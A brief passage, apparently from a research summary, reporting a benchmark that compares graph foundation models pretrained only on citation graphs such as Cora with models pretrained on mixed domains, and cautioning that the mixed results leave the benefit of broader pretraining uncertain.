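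In their benchmark, they also tested what a model loses if it learns only from citation networks, by pretraining the eight GFMs on Cora and two other citation graphs and comparing the results with pretraining on a mixture of areas. In five of the seven areas, pretraining only on citation graphs gave the worse result for at least half of the model-dataset pairs. On molecules, it was often as good as the mixture or slightly better. But chance alone would produce half, and the count doesn't reflect the size of each difference, so the benefit of broader pretraining for these models is still uncertain.
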